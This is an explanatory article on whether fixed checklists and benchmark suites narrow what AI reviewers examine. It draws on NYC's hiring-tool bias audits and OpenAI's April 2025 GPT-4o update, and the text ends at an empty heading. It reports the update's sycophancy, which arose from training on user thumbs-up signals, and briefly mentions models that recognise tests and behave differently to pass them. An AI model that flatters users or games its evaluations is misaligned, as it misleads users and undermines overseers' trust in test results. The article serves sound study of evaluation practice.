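# Do standard checklists and benchmark suites narrow what reviewers of AI systems examine?

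## What fixed checklists and benchmark suites do in an AI review

In an external review of an AI system, people outside the developer examine the system or the developer's practices. Laws and some authors call much the same thing an audit. Reviewers may give the system questions and tasks and study its responses, interview the people who built it, or check the company's safety procedures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen organisations worldwide that do this work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include.

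Governments and evaluators have responded by trying to fix more of the review in advance. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Japan, the United States and the European Union, set out in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects shared practice to make evaluations easier to compare. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had earlier said that evaluators should be able to specify a good test in advance and that a small team should be able to finish it in about a month. It also said the result should depend as little as possible on the personal judgement of a few people, so that an outsider can check it.

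The objection to a fixed checklist is that reviewers may examine little that isn't on it. Every review that used the list would then miss the problems nobody had thought to include, and the reviews would all agree.

### Checklists, templates and benchmark suites

A checklist is a fixed list of items that a reviewer must look at or answer. The NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, has drawn up questions for independent evaluators, including whether the developer has adequate controls to ensure periodic monitoring of the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A reader who checks a company's report against it must answer narrower questions, such as "Does the report state the level of agreement between human graders?"

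A template is a fixed form for a review's report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes one with six kinds of context, such as who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered and what resources the auditor could access. Under the access heading, a reviewer would record which version of the model the developer supplied. A reviewer may still report a finding that fits no heading, but has to add a place for it.

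A benchmark suite is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on every system. One example is ProtocolQA, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, in which a typical item is a multiple-choice question about a laboratory protocol. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI rewrote the items as open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but it also meant that nobody could compare o3's score with scores on the original version. A suite produces a score. The transcript, which is the full record of what the system wrote and did during the test, contains much more information, but someone has to decide to read it.

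Reviewers often combine these instruments. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a package for outside reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University. It has interview questions for everyone from executives to end-users, a grading table that covers each stage from the first idea to monitoring after release, and a report template. A row of the table describes four levels of practice. For instance, a team gets the lowest process grade on "organisational feasibility" if it never considered how people do the task today. The reviewer then gives the system one of four overall ratings. The lowest means the developer gave too little access for a proper evaluation.

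### From open-ended probing to a single metric

A review can be more or less fixed in advance. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), written for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, arranges reviews from broadest to narrowest scope and divides that range into four bands: exploratory, structured, focused and specific.

Exploratory work corresponds to open-ended review, in which the reviewer has no preset list of items and starts from familiar issues but also follows whatever looks odd. Some red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts by testers to make a system behave badly, is exploratory. For example, OpenAI told its red-teamers for GPT-4o to look for novel risks as well as to stress-test existing safeguards. Bogen also cites an open-ended study of an AI system in a hospital, which showed how much depended on the nurses who interpreted and passed on the system's recommendations. A test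 of the model alone could hardly have shown this. She also points out that without a standard method it is hard to say whether an exploratory review was good enough, and that a company running its own review has great latitude to avoid topics that would embarrass it.

In a structured assessment, reviewers work through a defined set of harms. A public red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, for example, used 21 categories, ranging from bad mathematics to surveillance. Bogen finds that such taxonomies provide a baseline and save practitioners a good deal of time they would otherwise spend arguing about priorities. But the taxonomies usually don't specify a method, so two organisations can cover the same topics and still differ widely in how they investigate them and what they conclude.

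A focused assessment examines a single harm by several methods. Studies of the pretrial risk scores used in US courts, for example, started with statistics and went on to examine the many ways the tools perpetuated unfairness. A specific assessment, the narrowest kind, compares one property with a defined metric or requirement. The *Gender Shades* study measured how often commercial software misjudged a person's gender from a photograph, broken down by gender and skin tone. The researchers credit that approach with getting three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially. A broader, vaguer critique might not have had the same effect as a single clear number. But a scope defined too narrowly limits which harms anyone can detect, and Bogen warns practitioners against jumping to metrics too early.

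Benchmark suites sit at the specific end. Checklists can sit almost anywhere between structured and specific, depending on whether an item names a topic ("privacy") or a measurement. Bogen treats independence as a separate matter, since a company can explore its own model very broadly and an outsider can compute only one ratio. In a later talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) declined to call either approach better without first asking "better at what?"

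### Consistency and coverage

Consistency is the degree to which different reviewers reach the same findings on the same system. Its simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items answered by both reviewers on which they gave the same answer. Two reviewers who match on 18 items out of 20 have an agreement of 90 per cent. This figure overstates their skill when most items are clean. Two people who each marked nine items in ten as clean at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so statisticians often use measures that correct for chance.

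Coverage is the share of important problems that a review can find. It is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many problems a real system has. Experimenters get round this by planting faults themselves.

Two reviewers can agree completely and still miss problems that matter. In an invented example, a bank hires two reviewers to examine its customer-service chatbot and gives both the same checklist of 20 items. The chatbot has ten problems that matter. Six fall under separate items on the checklist, and four aren't covered by it. One of those four is that the chatbot quotes the wrong deadline for disputing a charge whenever a customer writes in Spanish. Both reviewers work carefully, find the six listed problems and mark the other 14 items as clean. Their agreement is 100 per cent, but their coverage is only 60 per cent. Neither report mentions the wrong deadline, because neither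 reviewer tried a conversation in Spanish.

Percentage agreement counts only the items on the list, so an unlisted problem can never lower it.

Now suppose that two other reviewers get the same amount of time and no checklist. Each finds five of the ten problems, and two of those are the same. Together they find eight problems, of which they share two, so their agreement is 25 per cent. Each does worse alone than the reviewers with the checklist, but together they cover 80 per cent of the problems. They disagree here because they looked in different places, but carelessness could just as well have produced the same agreement figure.

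### Omission and narrowing

The bank's checklist had no item on languages other than English, as anyone can confirm by reading it. Reading the list is not enough to show that it caused the reviewers to miss the problem. Narrowing here means that using a checklist makes reviewers less likely to find issues that are not on it. To show that, one has to know what the same kind of reviewer would have found without the list.

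Suppose 30 in 100 reviewers would notice the Spanish-language fault without a checklist. If 30 also notice it with the checklist, the list omitted the fault but did not narrow the review. If only 12 notice it, the list narrowed the review, lowering the detection rate by 18 percentage points. If 40 notice it, perhaps because the list helped them finish routine work quickly, the list improved detection of a fault it did not include. If almost nobody would notice the fault with or without the list, removing the list would not help, and reviewers would need a better list or better knowledge.

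A fair comparison needs the same system, the same amount of time and reviewers of similar skill, preferably assigned at random. Studies of AI review rarely meet these conditions. Kim and colleagues tried their package on a retired document-tagging tool at a private firm and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the two systems, and then six outside experts. The interviews turned up problems, such as a project that began because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI. The researchers make no causal claim, and they leave a comparison with teams that rely on existing practice to future work. They grant that one-off reviews without the package may find similar issues, but they think those reviews lack comparability and a common set of expectations.

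A benchmark suite is a program that runs fixed tasks and counts right answers, so it can only narrow the attention of the people who use it. Testing for that effect requires comparing whole teams, to see whether a team that ran the suite found fewer problems the suite doesn't cover than a similar team that spent the same number of days another way.

### How a list could narrow a review

There are at least six ways in which this might happen. They are hypotheses, and some have better support than others.

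A reviewer watching for 20 items on a checklist may have less attention left for anything else, and may see an odd response without recognizing it as a finding. Bogen reports that advocates of exploratory work make a related argument, that too much specification reinforces a narrow idea of which risks are urgent. She also reports that relying on established methods can lead researchers to discount what is hard to quantify.

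In open-ended work, reviewers must judge for themselves when they have examined enough, which is uncomfortable. With a checklist, they may stop after the last item. Kim and colleagues provide rules that turn the grades in their table into a rating for the whole system, so a reviewer who has filled in every row has finished as far as the rating is concerned. A clear end point is convenient, but it may also end a search that a curious reviewer would have continued.

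People may also underestimate what a list leaves out, because a long, orderly list looks complete and whatever falls under "other" looks small. The six experts whom Kim and colleagues consulted heard a ten-minute presentation of the package, and most judged it sound and free of major gaps, although some proposed changes for companies that build on another firm's model. Ten minutes is enough to judge whether the listed items make sense, but it leaves little time to think of what is missing. Psychologists have tested for this underestimation using incomplete fault trees (diagrams of the ways a machine can fail).

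A clean checklist may be mistaken for evidence on matters it does not cover, mainly by people who read the review and might otherwise have ordered a further search. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes managers who see a passing result and assume the risk is gone without asking what passed. This is one practitioner's opinion, offered without data. Bogen also worries about "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence", and adds that an organisation may cite an existing taxonomy to defend not exploring further.

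Compulsory checklists can also take up the time available for other work. Reviewers do the compulsory items first and may run out of days before they reach the optional ones. They often have few days to begin with. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before release and, NPR reports, received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, but this doesn't show that fixed work crowded out open-ended work, since it might have had to drop some of both. Still, where a checklist is compulsory and the rest of the review is not, it is fairly clear that reviewers who run short of time will drop the optional work.

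Finally, the reviewed party may prepare for the list. McCaslin and colleagues recall how Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and they cite findings that AI companies have tried several variants of a model to overfit particular benchmarks, which means tuning the model to the test at the expense of what the test is supposed to measure. This affects the system and hardly affects the reviewer's attention. Developers focus on whatever the test measures, and a good score becomes weaker evidence about everything else. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, compares the model's results on them with its results on the rest, and gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot optimise for single tasks. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private task to see whether it is any good.

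Evaluators told NPR they are concerned about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. This resembles a developer preparing a model for the test, but it can happen without the developer intending it. A fixed, familiar set of tasks is presumably easier for a model to recognise than ones a reviewer improvises, although a model can also recognise open-ended probing as a test.

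### How a list can widen a review

Reviewers forget things because they work in a hurry, have specialities, and can easily overlook omissions. In a long technical report, they notice a wrong number more readily than a missing one. A checklist prompts them to look for each item on it.

A checklist can reveal an omission common to all the reports under review, which is hard to see by comparing them with one another. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of the test material and on elicitation conditions, meaning what the testers had done to draw out the model's best performance. STREAM is not an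 independent standard here, however, because McCaslin and colleagues cite the o3 and Claude 4 reports in arguing for it.

A list can also send reviewers to people and stages they would otherwise have skipped. Kim and colleagues found that many existing tools for responsible AI concentrate on technical stages and technical staff. Their own interview protocol also includes questions for end-users. At the housing agency, one end-user said that staff wanted concrete information about the model's effects on the people it was meant to help, but had no way to get it. A reviewer who had only the code and the test results would probably not have learned this. The researchers used a set protocol to interview people about the first system, and drafted their grading table partly from those interviews. When they applied the table to that system, they found that the protocol lacked questions for certain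 roles and stages, so they expanded it before going on to the second system.

The claim that checklists widen a review needs the same evidence as the claim that they narrow it, though. The study of the three model reports had no group of readers who worked without STREAM, so it shows what reviewers can find with a checklist but not how much an expert would have found unaided.

Both effects can occur in the same review. Suppose that reviewers without a list have a 40 per cent chance of finding any given problem. With a list, the chance rises to 90 per cent for listed problems and falls to 10 per cent for unlisted ones, which would be severe narrowing. For the bank's chatbot, with six listed problems and four unlisted, a reviewer without the list finds four problems on average. A reviewer with the list finds 5.8, so coverage rises despite the narrowing. If the list contained only two of the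 ten problems, the average would fall to 2.6. The same narrowing can therefore be tolerable or disastrous, depending on how many of the problems the list includes and how serious the omitted ones are.

### Three questions for any missed problem

When a review has missed something, or caught it, three questions help to establish what the list had to do with it.

1. Was the problem on the list? The list itself usually answers this, although a broad item such as "safety" can leave room for argument. If the item was there and the reviewers still missed the problem, the fault lies in how they carried out the review or in how they measured.
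2. Would reviewers without the list have found it? This is the test for narrowing, and hindsight is a poor guide to it, since almost any problem looks findable once someone has found it. The best evidence comes from experiments that give some people a list and others none, as researchers have done with financial auditors. Failing that, it helps to know whether anyone who was working without a list at the time noticed the problem.
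3. What did the list add? It may have caught problems that open-ended reviewers tend to forget, or produced results that a regulator could compare across companies. The rules now taking shape for AI evaluators rest largely on gains of this kind, and a verdict that counts only the misses would leave them out.

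## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city prescribes which groups the auditor compares and which calculation to use, so the audit works much like a short checklist.

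### Which tools, which auditors and which groups

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For the law to apply, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If two employers use the same product, the law may therefore require an audit only from the one that relies more on its score. Software that only screens CVs can be covered even if a person makes the final choice, but software that looks for people who haven't applied is not.

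The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

Auditors must compare men with women, then seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The categories come from a form that employers already file with the federal government. If a group makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, the auditor may leave out that group's ratio but must explain why and still report its numbers.

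The employer then has to post a summary on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must notify applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

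### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that score people but do not select them, auditors use the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

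Suppose a tool considers 200 applicants and selects 95 of them. The table sorts the same 200 people first by sex and then by age.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Fifty or younger | 150 | 85 | 56.7% | 1.00 |
| Over fifty | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.35 |

The employer would have to publish the first two rows, along with the figures for race and ethnicity, but nobody would have to calculate the last two. An applicant who read the summary would see a ratio of 0.90 but could not tell from it that the tool selected older people at about a third of the rate of younger ones.

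The rule covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, note that the required audit leaves out disability, age and religion, which are all central to US employment law. Both the rule and the department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describe the required calculations as a minimum, so an auditor is free to add age.

In *New Research*, Consumer Reports describes a real case of this kind. A tutoring company settled a suit brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, which claimed that the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A comparison of men with women might have shown very little, since the software allegedly turned away older people of both sexes. Consumer Reports also describes a reporter who answered an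 AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. The city's audit would not test for that either, because it compares how groups fare and does not check whether the scores are accurate.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the four-fifths rule), but Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action, whatever the result, although other discrimination laws still apply. One example audit in the department's rule covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, against 75 per cent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain some of the gap. But an employer with thousands of applicants and the same ratio could publish it and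 keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

### Compliance and enforcement

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

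The researchers don't conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have posted the report somewhere the students couldn't find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases from a violation, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

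Some employers apparently paid for audits and kept the results private. Several audit providers described such clients to Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the maximum fine, put at $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues.

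The ratios that employers did publish are therefore hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found 386 of them in 13 distinct reports, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet audit providers told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many tools, perhaps most, violate that rule. Wright and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that employers with good results were more willing to post them.

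Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The results were less favourable, with 53 per cent of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because a full audit of one tool contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity and 14 for the combinations), and a single ratio below 0.8 puts the audit among the 53 per cent.

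They also found that 83 per cent of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. If all the unidentified applicants belonged to whichever group was under examination, which is an extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If the unidentified applicants instead resembled the identified ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28 per cent.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble identifying violations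 when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one.

These are failures of compliance and enforcement, and they would be just as serious if the audit covered every protected group. Even if all 391 employers had posted flawless audits, applicants over fifty would have learned nothing about how the tools treated people their age. Adding age to the required table would not get more employers to post audits. The narrow definition of a covered tool is a separate problem, since it lets employers avoid the audit altogether but does not affect what a hired auditor examines.

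### Changes in 2026

Most of the recent changes concern enforcement and liability. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out audits under the law, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. In *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

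In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York State's human rights law that may matter more to older applicants. The law now expressly recognises claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that this raises the risk of using a tool with a known disparity, and of not testing a tool even when no law requires an audit. Unlike Local Law 144, the amendment would give an employer with the invented tool above a reason to calculate the age ratio.

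Illinois has taken a broader approach. Since January 1, 2026, employers there violate civil rights law if their use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against any protected class (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). They must also tell employees that they use AI in these decisions. None of these changes added a group to New York City's required audit.

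### What the fixed metric made possible

Independent audits of hiring software existed before the city began to enforce its law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites a case study of candidate-screening software that Wilson and colleagues published in 2021. But employers did not have to buy an audit, and auditors could choose which groups to compare and which measure to use. Local Law 144 gave employers a reason to pay for an audit and gave auditors a calculation that needs little more than counts of applicants. The fixed categories also make it harder to make a tool look good by reporting only the groups for which it does well.

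Standard metrics also let researchers check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset because all of them were supposed to report the same quantities for the same groups. If each auditor had picked its own measure, the researchers could hardly have counted the audits that contained a ratio below 0.8. Several people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought a standard metric was important, provided it suited its purpose. One compared the law to the first pancake, a bad attempt that has to come before better ones.

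However, the results are less comparable than the formula suggests. The denominator is the rate for the most selected group, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of audits, generally because auditors differed over which groups could be used for the denominator.

The data varied even more. An audit may pool records from several employers, and a reader often can't tell how many came from the employer that posted it. Where an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the department sets no requirements. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that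 the rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or how they should interpret the evidence.

The formula for scoring tools would have a further weakness even if every auditor applied it the same way. It uses the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, giving an official ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 men and four women, the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 4 per cent divided by 16 per cent, or 0.25.

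The defence therefore holds in part. The law produced audits that people outside the companies could collect, count and criticise, which is a real gain over having almost none. But it did not make the results comparable across employers, so an impact ratio of 0.90 can mean different things at different companies.

### Did the metric displace wider audits?

The required categories leave out age and disability, so the omission is beyond dispute. The evidence of narrowing is much weaker.

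The most suggestive evidence is Gerchick and colleagues' finding that nearly every audit they reviewed published results for exactly the groups the law requires, even though auditors were free to add more. The law's list of groups may have narrowed the audits, but it seems at least as likely that employers bought the cheapest audit that satisfied the law and would have bought none if the law hadn't required one. Groves and colleagues report that clients asked auditors whether complying was a good use of resources, and people who ask that are unlikely to have been planning a more thorough audit at their own expense. Employers also only have to post a summary, so some auditors may have tested for age bias without the public learning of it.

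*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas, comes closest to describing a broader audit that was cut down. It presents software that "tailors our broader bias auditing framework" to the requirements of Local Law 144. But it doesn't report that any client switched from the broader audit to the narrower one.

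Other evidence suggests that the mandatory audit can lead to broader review. Groves and colleagues found that some posted reports contained only the required ratios, while others went much further and assessed how the company governed its algorithms. Several interviewees used the audit to sell training, legal advice or help with data management, and two said that this wider work paid better than helping with the audit itself. Another said that the law had got clients thinking about responsible AI. All of them were describing services they sell, so they were probably somewhat optimistic. Advice on governance also does not replace testing, since a company could have an excellent data management policy and never calculate a selection rate for people over fifty.

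There is better evidence that the audits misled people who read or publicised them. Gerchick and colleagues note that when the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. An employer that believes such claims may see no need for a wider audit, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

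A direct test of narrowing would compare audits under Local Law 144 with audits the same firms did before it, or for clients elsewhere, to see whether the firms stopped testing for age. None of these studies made that comparison. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover age, disability and pregnancy, and newer proposals for third-party assessment cover much more than a single ratio. Requiring audits to cover more characteristics would address the omission whether or not the current list has narrowed what auditors examine.

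Removing the city's list of required tests might not help, because auditors work for clients who have reasons to avoid further testing. If an employer commissioned an age comparison and the ratio came back as 0.35, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that result as evidence. The employer might well refuse the test even if the city had never specified any others.

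## The GPT-4o update that passed its release tests in April 2025

New York's required calculation leaves out age, and nobody can say whether auditors would have tested for it if the law had not required that calculation. The evidence is better for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. No release test measured the fault that made OpenAI withdraw the update within days. Some people who tried the new version before its release felt that something was wrong with it, but OpenAI released it anyway.

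The update's fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's main account of the episode, describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, describes one user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

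### How the update became sycophantic

In this stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

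OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction to an answer, but a month of similarly pleasing answers may be bad for that user.

Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, and the changes may have caused trouble only when combined. The review of the finished model was therefore the main chance to catch the problem.

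### What each part of the review showed

In the offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts and scored it on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI must have known about the problem, since the Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

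The spot checks came closest to open-ended review. People who know the Model Spec well talk at length with each new model and judge, partly by taste, whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch what automated tests miss. Some testers said the updated GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

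Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Their account and OpenAI's post could both be true if the team used the word "sycophancy" among themselves but never put it in a formal objection. But if the employees are right, the people who made the decision could have had a much more specific warning than the post suggests.

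The safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, though OpenAI also checked answers on topics such as suicide and health. A bad result could stop a release. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Its post gives no safety results for the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, so this one presumably did well. Tests built around malicious users would have found little wrong with it, because the people who get bad advice from a flattering model usually aren't malicious. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

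Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version, and four employees told the Times that people were more likely to return to it daily.

This result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the trial, so a model that flattered people could do well in both. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have given the same wrong answer with more statistical confidence.

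### The decision to release

The update had good scores and satisfied users, but OpenAI's testers had subjective misgivings about it. OpenAI released it, citing the users' positive response. The company later called this the wrong decision and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about AI and software, thinks the biggest mistake was overruling the vibe checks on the basis of automated tests and the user trial.

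The decision to release the update despite testers' objections was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because testers also raise false alarms. Suppose they object to eight updates out of 20, and two of those eight turn out to be bad. A company that stops every update they object to will avoid two bad releases but delay six good ones. Those delays may well be worth accepting for a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's posts don't report how many earlier updates testers disliked but users had no trouble with, so an outsider can't tell how much weight the testers' objection to this one deserved.

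However, the company could have delayed the update for a few days to turn the testers' misgivings into a test. Their complaint was vague, but it was specific enough to suggest what to test. For example, staff could have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counted how many each one praised.

### Failing to notice and failing to count

A review can fail because nobody notices a problem or because the people in charge disregard what someone noticed. Critics of checklists usually have the first failure in mind, and narrowing in the strict sense refers to it too. But OpenAI's testers noticed at least part of the problem, and the narrowing came afterwards, in what the company accepted as evidence. A low safety score could stop a launch, but an expert's sense that the model was off did not stop this one, and perhaps could not have.

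OpenAI says it considered the testers' view before deciding whether to launch the update. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, which implies that it had not done so before.

OpenAI again gave measured gains more weight than sycophancy when it chose which version to restore. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. Although everyone now knew about the sycophancy, the company kept that version because it did not want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding.

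OpenAI's monitoring of live conversations is closer to a failure to notice. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The April update was live for only a few days and can't account for most of them, but the cases show how serious a problem missing from the investigators' list can be.

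The two failures need different remedies. If reviewers don't notice a problem, it may help to give them more time without a list, or to bring in people with other backgrounds. If the company discounts what they notice, more open-ended testing will only produce more warnings for it to discount. The company needs a rule for what happens when a tester objects, such as holding the release until someone has investigated. Outside reviewers need such a rule even more, because they usually can't be present when the developer decides.

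This evidence comes from a single case in which a developer reviewed its own product. OpenAI's posts are the main source, and the company had an interest in describing the testers' warning as vague. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide a partial check through interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, although some spoke with the company's approval. Nobody gave the same update to a second team that had no scored tests, so the case can't show whether those tests made the experts less likely to identify sycophancy by name. People also tend to remember a tester's unease only when the release goes wrong.

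### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to add the sycophancy tests that its release process had lacked. It also said it would give spot checks more weight in final decisions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Its most important promise was to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. This could catch faults for which nobody has written a test.

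Outsiders can check the new tests more easily than the new rule. OpenAI publishes system cards, which are reports on a model's safety testing, for models it releases, so if testers persuaded it to drop an update, it would normally publish no card.

### How the list grew

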